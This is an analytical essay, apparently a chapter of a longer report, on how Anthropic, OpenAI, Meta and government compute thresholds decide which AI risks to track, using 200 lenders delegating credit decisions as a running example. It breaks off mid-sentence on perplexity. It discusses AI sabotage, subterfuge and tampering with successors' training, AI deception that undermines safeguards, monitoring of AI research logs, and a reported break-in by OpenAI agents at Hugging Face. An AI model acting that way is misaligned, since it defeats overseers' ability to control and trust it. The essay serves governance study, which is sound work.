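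The policy now relies heavily on two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals, and Anthropic reports whether it meets them. In October, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded that an automated system for finding jailbreaks had met its goal of doing at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. The goal covered only filters for chemical and biological weapons.

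The second kind of document, a Risk Report, comes out every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, describes the danger that remains from each threat model, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that danger. The gap in the contractors' filters came to light in one of these reports. Karnofsky had noticed a similar benefit from an earlier report on safeguards. When colleagues discussed loosening a protection, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

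### Reliance enters the table

The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Its main table lists four thresholds, in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold".

| Threshold | What sets it off | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | A catastrophic attack by individuals or small groups |
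| New types of chemical or biological weapon | AI that can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need | An attack as bad as COVID-19, or worse |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | Sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research and development | AI that does the work of top research teams or dramatically speeds it up | Threats to international security and sudden shifts in power |

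The third threshold depends partly on how a model is used. The same model could fall below the threshold at a company that uses it to draft emails and above it at a company that lets it run the computer systems. As in the lending example, any capability evaluation would give the same result in both cases. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside large AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety. It may later apply to AI in government and other high-stakes settings.

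In the policy, reliance on AI matters because it gives a particular misaligned system the opportunity to commit sabotage. Anthropic promises to report on its systems' capabilities and tendencies, how it monitors them and how much risk remains. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems won't commit sabotage. If that argument succeeds, the policy contains no further objection to relying on the systems more. But the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue even if no system ever committed sabotage.

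Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies the threshold in this way. Its contents list includes the claim that certain kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use inside Anthropic. This is a judgment about whether a model would act against its users or Anthropic, not about how many decisions users have handed over to it.

Anthropic says that its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and its research on societal impacts address concerns that the table doesn't cover. It also defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to include existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A severe form of gradual disempowerment could fit that definition. Anthropic could add it to a Risk Report as a fifth threat model, but the table so far has no threshold for it.

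The fourth threshold could apply to energy, robotics or weapons research, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It gives three reasons: AI systems are probably strong in this field, faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers, and the field is easier to assess than the others.

### A threshold that looks beyond one model

The threshold for automated research is also the one that has moved furthest from testing a single model. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. The first is for models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second depends on the pace of progress across several models. AI capabilities would have to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over a long period without it. Automated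 research must also plausibly have caused much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computation they use and its efficiency, so effective computation grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

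In the August report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76 times instead of 81. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that it hadn't.

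On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day, it stated in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of a whole research programme.

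Anthropic delegates some of its own AI research to Claude. It warns in its prospectus that, as Claude does more of the work, some processes may become hard for any group of people to understand and control. Anthropic's plan for this threshold is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. This is much closer to monitoring delegation than anything in the 2023 policy, but it is feasible only because Anthropic is both the developer and the user, so it can read its own records.

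Even here, the threshold doesn't measure how much work people have handed over. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that the second route doesn't apply if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, and Anthropic gives AI more of the research each year just to maintain the same pace. Its staff would make fewer of the decisions each year, but the company would cross the threshold only once its models could replace all the researchers.

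### Objections to the rewrite

Critics of the rewrite worried that a company will be most tempted to cut corners when a threshold is close, so they wanted promises it couldn't make excuses for breaking. Karnofsky grants the concern but thinks that rigid promises in a fast-changing field can commit a company to the wrong actions. Some feared that Anthropic, as the first to drop its promise openly, would encourage its competitors to do the same. Others expected regulators to conclude that the industry-wide recommendations weren't serious, since the company making them wouldn't follow them unless others did. Karnofsky replied that no leading company would have paused for long on its own under such a policy, and that it was better for regulators to know this. One commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more disappointed by what they saw as Karnofsky shirking responsibility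 for getting governments to regulate.

Nothing in the policy forces a company to write good Risk Reports or set demanding goals, as Karnofsky concedes. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and pressure those that publish poor ones.

Events in November offer some support to each side. Karnofsky had predicted that it would be easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer required a pause. By his account, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed the higher research threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic announced that it had met a comparable threshold before any single model had. But it did so in a securities filing, where a company can be liable for misleading investors, so the new policy may not be the reason for its candour.

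The critics can point out that Anthropic then wrote that it was still evaluating the implications, and that it withheld forecasts readers would need to check its decision. Its promise to delay when it is ahead requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, which is hard to get in a tight race. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that at the end of the month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses new frontier models to help improve later ones, and said the wait could grow. Losing two weeks matters to a company in a race, but the wait is a much weaker response than Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop until its safeguards were ready.

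### Two hundred lenders under version 3.4

If all the lenders in the example bought Claude, this policy would not require Anthropic to notice the shift away from human review. The weapons thresholds are irrelevant to lending, and the research threshold would not apply because no model has improved and nobody has automated any research.

The sabotage threshold comes closest to applying. The lenders rely heavily on the systems, which have access to loan records and perhaps to payments. But a credit system would also need enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to plausibly make a global catastrophe more likely, and approving car loans doesn't obviously give it that chance. Even if Anthropic decided that lending was a high-stakes setting, it could satisfy its own recommendation by showing that the systems wouldn't commit sabotage. The systems in the example do exactly what the lenders want,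 so that conclusion would probably be right, and the lenders could still move to 100% delegation.

Anthropic might not be able to see the whole shift either. Suppose the lenders divide their business equally among four developers. By the end, each developer's models make 22.5% of the sector's credit decisions without review, and a developer would need figures from the other three to learn that the total is 90%. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in any developer's figures. Anthropic's Usage Policy governs what each customer may do, but even if every lender complies, the sector can still end up with too few people who know how to assess a loan.

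Anthropic's case for the 2026 rewrite is that one developer can't make the world safe by stopping alone, since the others will carry on. A lender that keeps its human reviewers while the rest drop theirs is in the same position. For developers, Anthropic proposes that outside bodies decide which companies must show that their systems are safe, and judge whether they have done so. An equivalent for lending would need a financial supervisor that could set rules for all 200 lenders at once.

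Anthropic's newest proposals also don't cover lenders. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests laws built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. All five would apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. They could slow the arrival of better models, which the lenders don't need.

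## How company frameworks decide which risks to include: OpenAI, Meta and the persuasion category

In April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which included its rules for deciding which dangers need a capability threshold. OpenAI also dropped AI that is very good at persuading people, a danger it had tracked since 2023.

### Five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two lists. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves AI. They have thresholds that can hold up a model's release or even its development. The Research Categories, such as autonomous replication and nuclear weapons, have no thresholds of their own, and OpenAI mainly promises to keep studying them. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

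- **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of 2021.
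- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because there is no feasible way to put things right.

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's February 2025 framework influenced the list. Meta replaced that framework in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which has four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability isn't a separate requirement, but Meta considers a risk plausible only if it can define a scenario that it can simulate.

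The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) lists similar features: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. Marginal risk means danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines already create, much like "net new". The Forum's threshold for economic damage is tens of billions of dollars, which is lower than OpenAI's. The Forum is also less strict, saying that frameworks are "especially valuable" for risks with these features, while OpenAI and Meta require a risk to meet every criterion.

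### Would delegation qualify?

Delegation easily meets the first criterion. In the lending example, unnoticed refusals could damage a local economy, and by then few people could take the decisions back. Meta would also need a scenario it could simulate, but simulating a market of 200 lenders seems feasible. The path from local damage to whole societies losing influence is longer and more disputed.

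Whether the harm counts as severe depends on how many sectors are counted together. OpenAI's definition has no time limit, so this example covers ten years at the final rate of 1.8 million unreviewed decisions a year. If 2% of them are harmful mistakes, each of the 360,000 mistakes would have to cost about $560,000 for the total to reach $200 billion. Few car loans could do that much damage. If a hundred sectors of the same size did the same thing, an average cost of about $5,600 would be enough, but assessing each sector separately would still find that none of them caused severe harm.

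The definition also counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. People can lose influence without anyone dying or becoming poorer, so even an extreme case of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment might not count as severe.

Whether delegation is "net new" depends on the kind of decision. Lenders used credit-scoring software long before 2021, so a car loan that no person reviews is hardly a new outcome. But the criterion allows for differences in scale and cost. Frontier AI also lets firms delegate work that earlier software did badly, such as reading a small company's business plan.

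Because of the word "or", the last criterion can include slow harms. A harm that builds up over twenty years qualifies if nobody can feasibly undo it. OpenAI relies on this half of the criterion when it describes the risk from AI self-improvement as "potentially irremediable". The lending example alone probably wouldn't qualify, since lenders could train new credit officers, even if it took years. Severe gradual disempowerment would qualify almost by definition, because the people who wanted to reverse it would no longer have the influence to do so.

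Meta seems to read its criterion more narrowly than it is worded. It says harms that "unfold gradually", for example, may not qualify, and leaves them to its other safety processes. As worded, the criterion should include a gradual harm that nobody can undo.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that the risks it has in mind typically lack adequate warning signs, so developers may not have time to respond. This fits a sudden attack better than a slow drift. Five years of rising delegation among the lenders would be plenty of warning if someone collected the figures, but nobody is required to. Even years of signs might not be "adequate" warning, though, if a slow failure has no single point at which everyone recognises it, as Christiano thought.

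The "measurable" criterion is much harder to meet. OpenAI asks for capability evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, but in the lending example, the model's score doesn't change as delegation grows. If the potential for harm existed as soon as a model could assess loans, every model competent at office work would meet the criterion, even where people still check all the work.

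If a financial supervisor published the exact share of unreviewed credit decisions every month, the danger would be easy to measure in the ordinary sense. It would still fail OpenAI's criterion, because that share isn't a capability of any model.

OpenAI is more flexible when the work is its own. A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" is to make a generation's worth of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Both thresholds depend on what happens when people use the model, which OpenAI can check because it employs the researchers.

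The lenders' decisions wouldn't prompt a new test either. OpenAI applies the framework to new or updated deployments. These include an existing model if OpenAI changes its deployment conditions enough to make the old reports out of date, for example by releasing the weights. OpenAI hasn't changed the deployment when a lender stops checking the model's recommendations.

### How persuasion left the framework

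OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows what can happen to a slow, social danger even when a company has a way to grade models for it. The company's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It graded a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human-made content the model could match. Highly persuasive content is rare and takes people a lot of effort to make, but a model could produce any amount of content at whatever level it had reached, at almost no cost.

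| Level after safeguards | How persuasive the model is | What the 2023 rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an average person | Release |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Further development, but no release |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No further development |

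OpenAI thought a model at the highest level of persuasion risk would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy. Its recent models had already reached "medium" by the time it stopped testing for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The old rules would have blocked the release of a model one level higher unless safeguards lowered its score. Dropping the category removed a limit that OpenAI's models were getting close to, though there is no evidence that OpenAI dropped it for that reason.

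OpenAI gave different reasons. It said many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for state laws on the origins of AI-generated content. Its rules already banned people from using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the change, adds that the company will keep investigating misuse, including influence operations, and will restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

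OpenAI also said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for inclusion, and referred to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, but it didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. The definition had hardly changed since 2023, when OpenAI described a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. Under that earlier definition, OpenAI had considered persuasion dangerous enough to track. Severity may still be the most likely reason for the exclusion, because an election decided by AI persuasion doesn't directly kill anyone, and there is no agreed dollar value for the harm. Gradual disempowerment has the same difficulty, since it also harms people's ability to decide things for themselves.

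In 2023, OpenAI included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. The 2025 version mentions them under two areas that are now Research Categories. Social engineering appears under long-range autonomy, as a step in an attack that a model carries out by itself, and deception appears under undermining safeguards. OpenAI therefore still studies persuasion within the framework as a means to a cyberattack or sabotage, but has moved large-scale influence on people's beliefs outside it.

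The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion may be impossible to undo. People may think of a belief an AI talked them into as their own and see no reason to correct it, and a country can't easily rerun an old election. If he is right, persuasion meets the last criterion even when it works slowly. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the framework update as a whole but criticized it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

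OpenAI is probably right that a single company can't solve the problem of AI persuasion, but that is a weak reason to stop grading models for it. Other companies' models can write propaganda too, and voters need some way to judge where a video came from. But only the developer has a new model before release, so lawmakers who want to prepare for a more persuasive one depend on the developer to tell them it is coming.

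### Manipulation returns

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Three months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, to which both Google and OpenAI belong, had reported an emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own. Members that broadly agreed on what makes a risk extreme could still disagree about whether manipulation qualified.

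OpenAI restored manipulation to the risks covered by its published policies in May 2026, largely because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to address it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes.

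The new category has little practical effect so far. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other dangers in the document (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. When announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks.

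Monitoring covers what people do with a model, as any tool for detecting delegation would have to. But the monitoring OpenAI describes is meant to catch misuse, such as influence operations, and a lender that stops reviewing loans isn't misusing the model. The document's definition of systemic risk also includes harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but the lending example doesn't involve an incident.

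Meta's current framework has no category for manipulation, but one of its cybersecurity scenarios covers something similar. In it, scammers use AI to choose victims, win their trust over many messages and move the money, all far more cheaply than before. Each victim's loss may be small compared with the total, so Meta is evidently willing to add up the damage from many separate events. Unlike the lending example, this scenario has culprits, and testers can check whether a model has the skills they need. In the lending example, the harm requires the same skill that the lenders are paying for.

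### Meta's scenario of fading oversight

A passage near the end of Meta's framework comes much closer to the lending example. It describes AI becoming deeply integrated into an organisation's work, with people depending on it for so long that they lose the skills to supervise it. As reliance grows throughout society, people may become unable to intervene effectively, without anyone having intended this. Lenders that no longer train credit officers would fit this description well, but Meta worries about systems that malfunction, while the lenders' systems do what the lenders want.

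Meta lists this scenario among emerging dangers, which it considers worth investigating but can't yet test well enough to include. It expects to need new kinds of evaluation and monitoring, including analysis of how people use its frontier models inside Meta. It doesn't propose similar monitoring of its customers. As with Anthropic's logs of its own research, monitoring would start with internal work, which the company can observe.

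Still, Meta has already found a way around one difficulty with delegation, which is that the harms are hard to predict. When it added loss of control as a full category in 2026, it said that many of the possible catastrophes, and their timing, might not be foreseeable. Its thresholds concern the failure of particular control mechanisms, such as the ability to monitor an AI system while it works, rather than a full list of catastrophes. A similar threshold for lending could apply when too few trained reviewers remained to take over from the AI, and nobody would have to predict a later credit crisis. But a supervisor would be better placed than Meta to count the reviewers.

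### Why keep the frameworks narrow?

The best defence of narrow criteria is that a framework with the power to halt a release should cover only the risks that a halt can prevent. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many developers have other policies for a broader range of risks, and that the nuclear and financial industries also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. A company with a few clear priorities can also devote more people and money to each.

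The events of August 2026 support this defence. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to Astra, and to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face the month before, by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and kept many projects involving Astra paused until they met stricter security requirements. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

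The pause was expensive, but it could help because OpenAI controlled the model and the danger came from what the model could do. Engineers could use the time to isolate their systems and improve monitoring. (The monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.) A similar pause would not make the 200 lenders keep their loan officers. They already have the models they need, and OpenAI has no safeguard to build in the meantime that would change their decision. If a framework regularly stopped work for dangers that stopping couldn't reduce, staff would have good reason to look for ways around it.

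This is a strong argument for leaving delegation out, but it works less well for persuasion. If a new model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, its developer could prevent a great deal of harm by not releasing it. Withholding a model at the "medium" level would prevent much less, because people can already get persuasive writing from other models or from each other. The argument therefore supports a high threshold for persuasion more than no threshold at all.

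Halting is also a smaller part of these frameworks than the defence suggests. In 2026, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as the instruction for its highest risk level, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for the level below. A company that expects to respond mostly with safeguards rather than by halting gives up less when it adds another risk to its list.

OpenAI is now revising its framework. In 2025, it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still in progress eleven days after the finding about Astra. The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, and none would extend the framework to harms that build up across many users.

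OpenAI's framework could cover more risks without letting every one of them halt a release. Nuclear weapons also didn't meet the criteria for a Tracked Category in 2025, and OpenAI moved them to the research list, where it promises to develop threat models and tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It made no such promise about persuasion, although it said it would keep studying persuasion outside the framework. Delegation would fit awkwardly even on the research list, which consists of things a model can do. OpenAI could list the ability to do office work so well that people stop checking the work, but it would need figures from its customers to find out whether they had stopped.

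## Thresholds on training compute and general capability

Company frameworks depend on tests, which can't be run until a model exists. Governments wanted to identify the models that deserved attention before that point, without relying on the developer's judgment. The United States in 2023 and the European Union in 2024 did this by setting thresholds on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model.

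### Why officials counted operations

Anyone who knows which chips a developer used, and for how long, can work out roughly how much computation it took to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year, and more chips in practice, because they rarely reach full speed.

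*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs. Compute is detectable because the largest AI computers contain tens of thousands of chips, use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes and fill buildings the size of several football fields. It is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can stop others from using a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

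Compute is quantifiable too. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, but would struggle to measure a researcher's talent. Finally, very few companies make the hardware. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, only ASML made the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactured most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

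Compute thresholds can help target dangerous models because developers who use more training compute tend to get more capable models. Developers can also estimate the amount before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without learning their secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms. A capability evaluation has few of these advantages, since it comes later and its result depends on how hard the testers try.

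### Regulating development or deployment

In most industries, regulators focus on products and how people use them. Sastry and colleagues expect AI rules to do the same, but they give two reasons why this wouldn't be enough for the most severe risks.

One, close to Anderljung and colleagues' point about proliferation, is that regulators can't reliably find everyone who is running a leaked or stolen model, since a copy may need only a few dozen chips. The other is that a model can do far more damage than the scale of its use would suggest. Someone could use it once to design a pathogen and then send the design around the world. A regulator who watched only the widest or most sensitive uses would miss that single use.

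The second reason applies in reverse to the 200 lenders. One unreviewed loan decision does almost no harm. Any danger comes from the number of such decisions, so a supervisor would need to watch for wide use, an approach that would miss the pathogen designer. Sastry and colleagues make a good case for regulating development, but it rests on dangers that a few people can cause with one copy of a model.

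### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They think regulators should use a compute threshold as an initial filter, to learn which models exist and to make companies spend money on understanding the risks. They would then base a model's safeguards on capability evaluations and risk assessments, and they think most AI regulation shouldn't depend on compute at all.

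Both governments used their thresholds in roughly this way. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the government, describe how they protected the models' weights, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

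The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though officials can also consider other factors, such as the number of users. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The American order also covered employment, but it required reports rather than setting thresholds. It gave the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers 180 days to report to the president on AI's effects on the labour market. The Secretary of Labor had to report on how well federal agencies could support workers who lost their jobs to AI and other new technology.

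The two reports covered the whole labour market, which is about the right scale for a diffuse danger. But they were due on a set date, whatever was happening in the labour market, and even alarming findings would not have obliged an employer or a developer to do anything. By contrast, a developer planning a single training run above 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government. Reports on jobs can also miss delegation. If a bank moved its loan officers into sales and let AI take over their decisions, its employment figures would stay the same.

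### The arithmetic of training and use

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes 6ND operations. N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing each token takes about 2N operations, because each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more per token.

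A model with 10¹¹ active parameters and 10¹³ training tokens would therefore need

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is 60% of the EU's line and 6% of the American one, so the model falls below both.

Running the finished model takes only the first part of the calculation, about 2N operations per token. Suppose customers use it for 10¹³ tokens a day. That is a lot for one model but not absurd, since Google said in July 2025 that it was processing more than 980 trillion tokens a month across its products, or about 3 × 10¹³ a day. Running the model then takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The second column gives the figures if customers hand over ten times as much work.

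| | 10¹³ tokens a day | 10¹⁴ tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the regulated number | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute for one day's use | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Time for use to match training compute | 3 days | about 7 hours |
| Time for use to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 days | 12 hours |
| Time for use to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 50 days | 5 days |

A model's size does not affect how soon the compute used to run it matches the compute used to train it. If a model with N parameters was trained on D tokens and customers use T tokens a day, this takes 6ND ÷ 2NT days, or 3D/T, because N cancels out. The two amounts are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

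Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that running models made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. They expect wider use to bring larger effects, both good and bad, but warn that the amount of use is only a rough guide to its effects because some uses matter far more than others.

### Would it help to count use as well?

A second threshold, on the computation that customers use, wouldn't be enough to fix this. In the lending example, the 200 lenders make 2 million credit decisions a year between them. If the model reads and writes 50,000 tokens for each decision, which is enough for a long application, some bank statements and a good deal of reasoning, it processes 10¹¹ tokens a year. With the model above, that takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the computation used to train it.

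Two A100 chips running at full speed could do that much arithmetic in a year. Real systems are less efficient and need extra capacity for busy hours, so the lenders might need a few dozen chips, but nobody would spot them from the air or from an electricity bill. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any controls to protect people's privacy, a sensible rule that would exempt computing on this scale.

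The amount of computation can also stay the same as delegation grows. If the model prepares a recommendation on every loan application from the start, it uses 2 × 10²² FLOP a year whether loan officers review 95% of the decisions or 10%. A threshold on use would identify the heaviest users of computation, who may not be the people who have delegated the most important decisions.

### Two criticisms of compute thresholds

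Most published criticism is about whether compute is a good proxy for capability. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the 6ND rule, Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much.

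Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper identified some real challenges but lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They accepted that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust the threshold. For any given training method, a developer who used less compute to avoid the rules would generally end up with a weaker model.

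Since then, developers have found more ways to improve a model without a larger main training run. They can let the finished model compute for longer on each answer, or use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output so that it gains some of the large model's skills with a fraction of the compute. A recital of the EU AI Act partly accounts for this by counting the compute used for synthetic training data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is now outdated because developers get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and a grader rewards success.

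The clearest evidence for Hooker's side came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. These included some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models, such as Fable, may still have needed more.

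*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports an even stronger view from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Compute would still matter, but more of it would go into experiments and synthetic data. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

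Hooker was therefore right that a threshold of 10²⁶ could soon miss some of the strongest models. Heim and Koessler can still defend their proposed remedy of updating the threshold and combining it with other measures.

The structural criticism would apply even to a perfect proxy for capability. The proxy's value, like the evaluation scores in the lending example, would stay the same as lenders stopped reviewing decisions.

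Heim and Koessler reason that people will use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so more is at stake if those models fail. This is a fair way to compare two models, since businesses rely far more on today's models than they did on GPT-2. But it can't show how reliance on the same model changes from year to year.

They also suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. This comes closer, though they point out that nobody knows the number of users before release, so it can't serve as a first filter. The combined measure would also miss the change in lending, because the developers have the same 200 lenders as customers at the start and at the end.

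The two criticisms call for different remedies. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would cover more strong models, but not the one in the arithmetic above, at 6 × 10²⁴. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover it, and the developer would then notify the regulator and test the model, perhaps very thoroughly. But if lenders later stopped reviewing the model's recommendations, that change would not trigger any further threshold.

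Better algorithms could even make coverage shrink as delegation grows. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would then take about 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. If the new model were also smaller and cheaper to run, more firms could afford to delegate work to it, just as models of that ability fell below the American threshold.

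A defender of thresholds could fairly point out that Heim and Koessler never offered compute as a measure of reliance on AI, and that they wanted regulation to depend mostly on other rules. Their filter can work well for its intended purpose, but a government that wants to know about delegation needs a separate source of information.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published the company's own measurements to start the process.

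Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For each token in a sample, testers look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They then take the average of −log p, called the loss, and

perplexity = e^loss,

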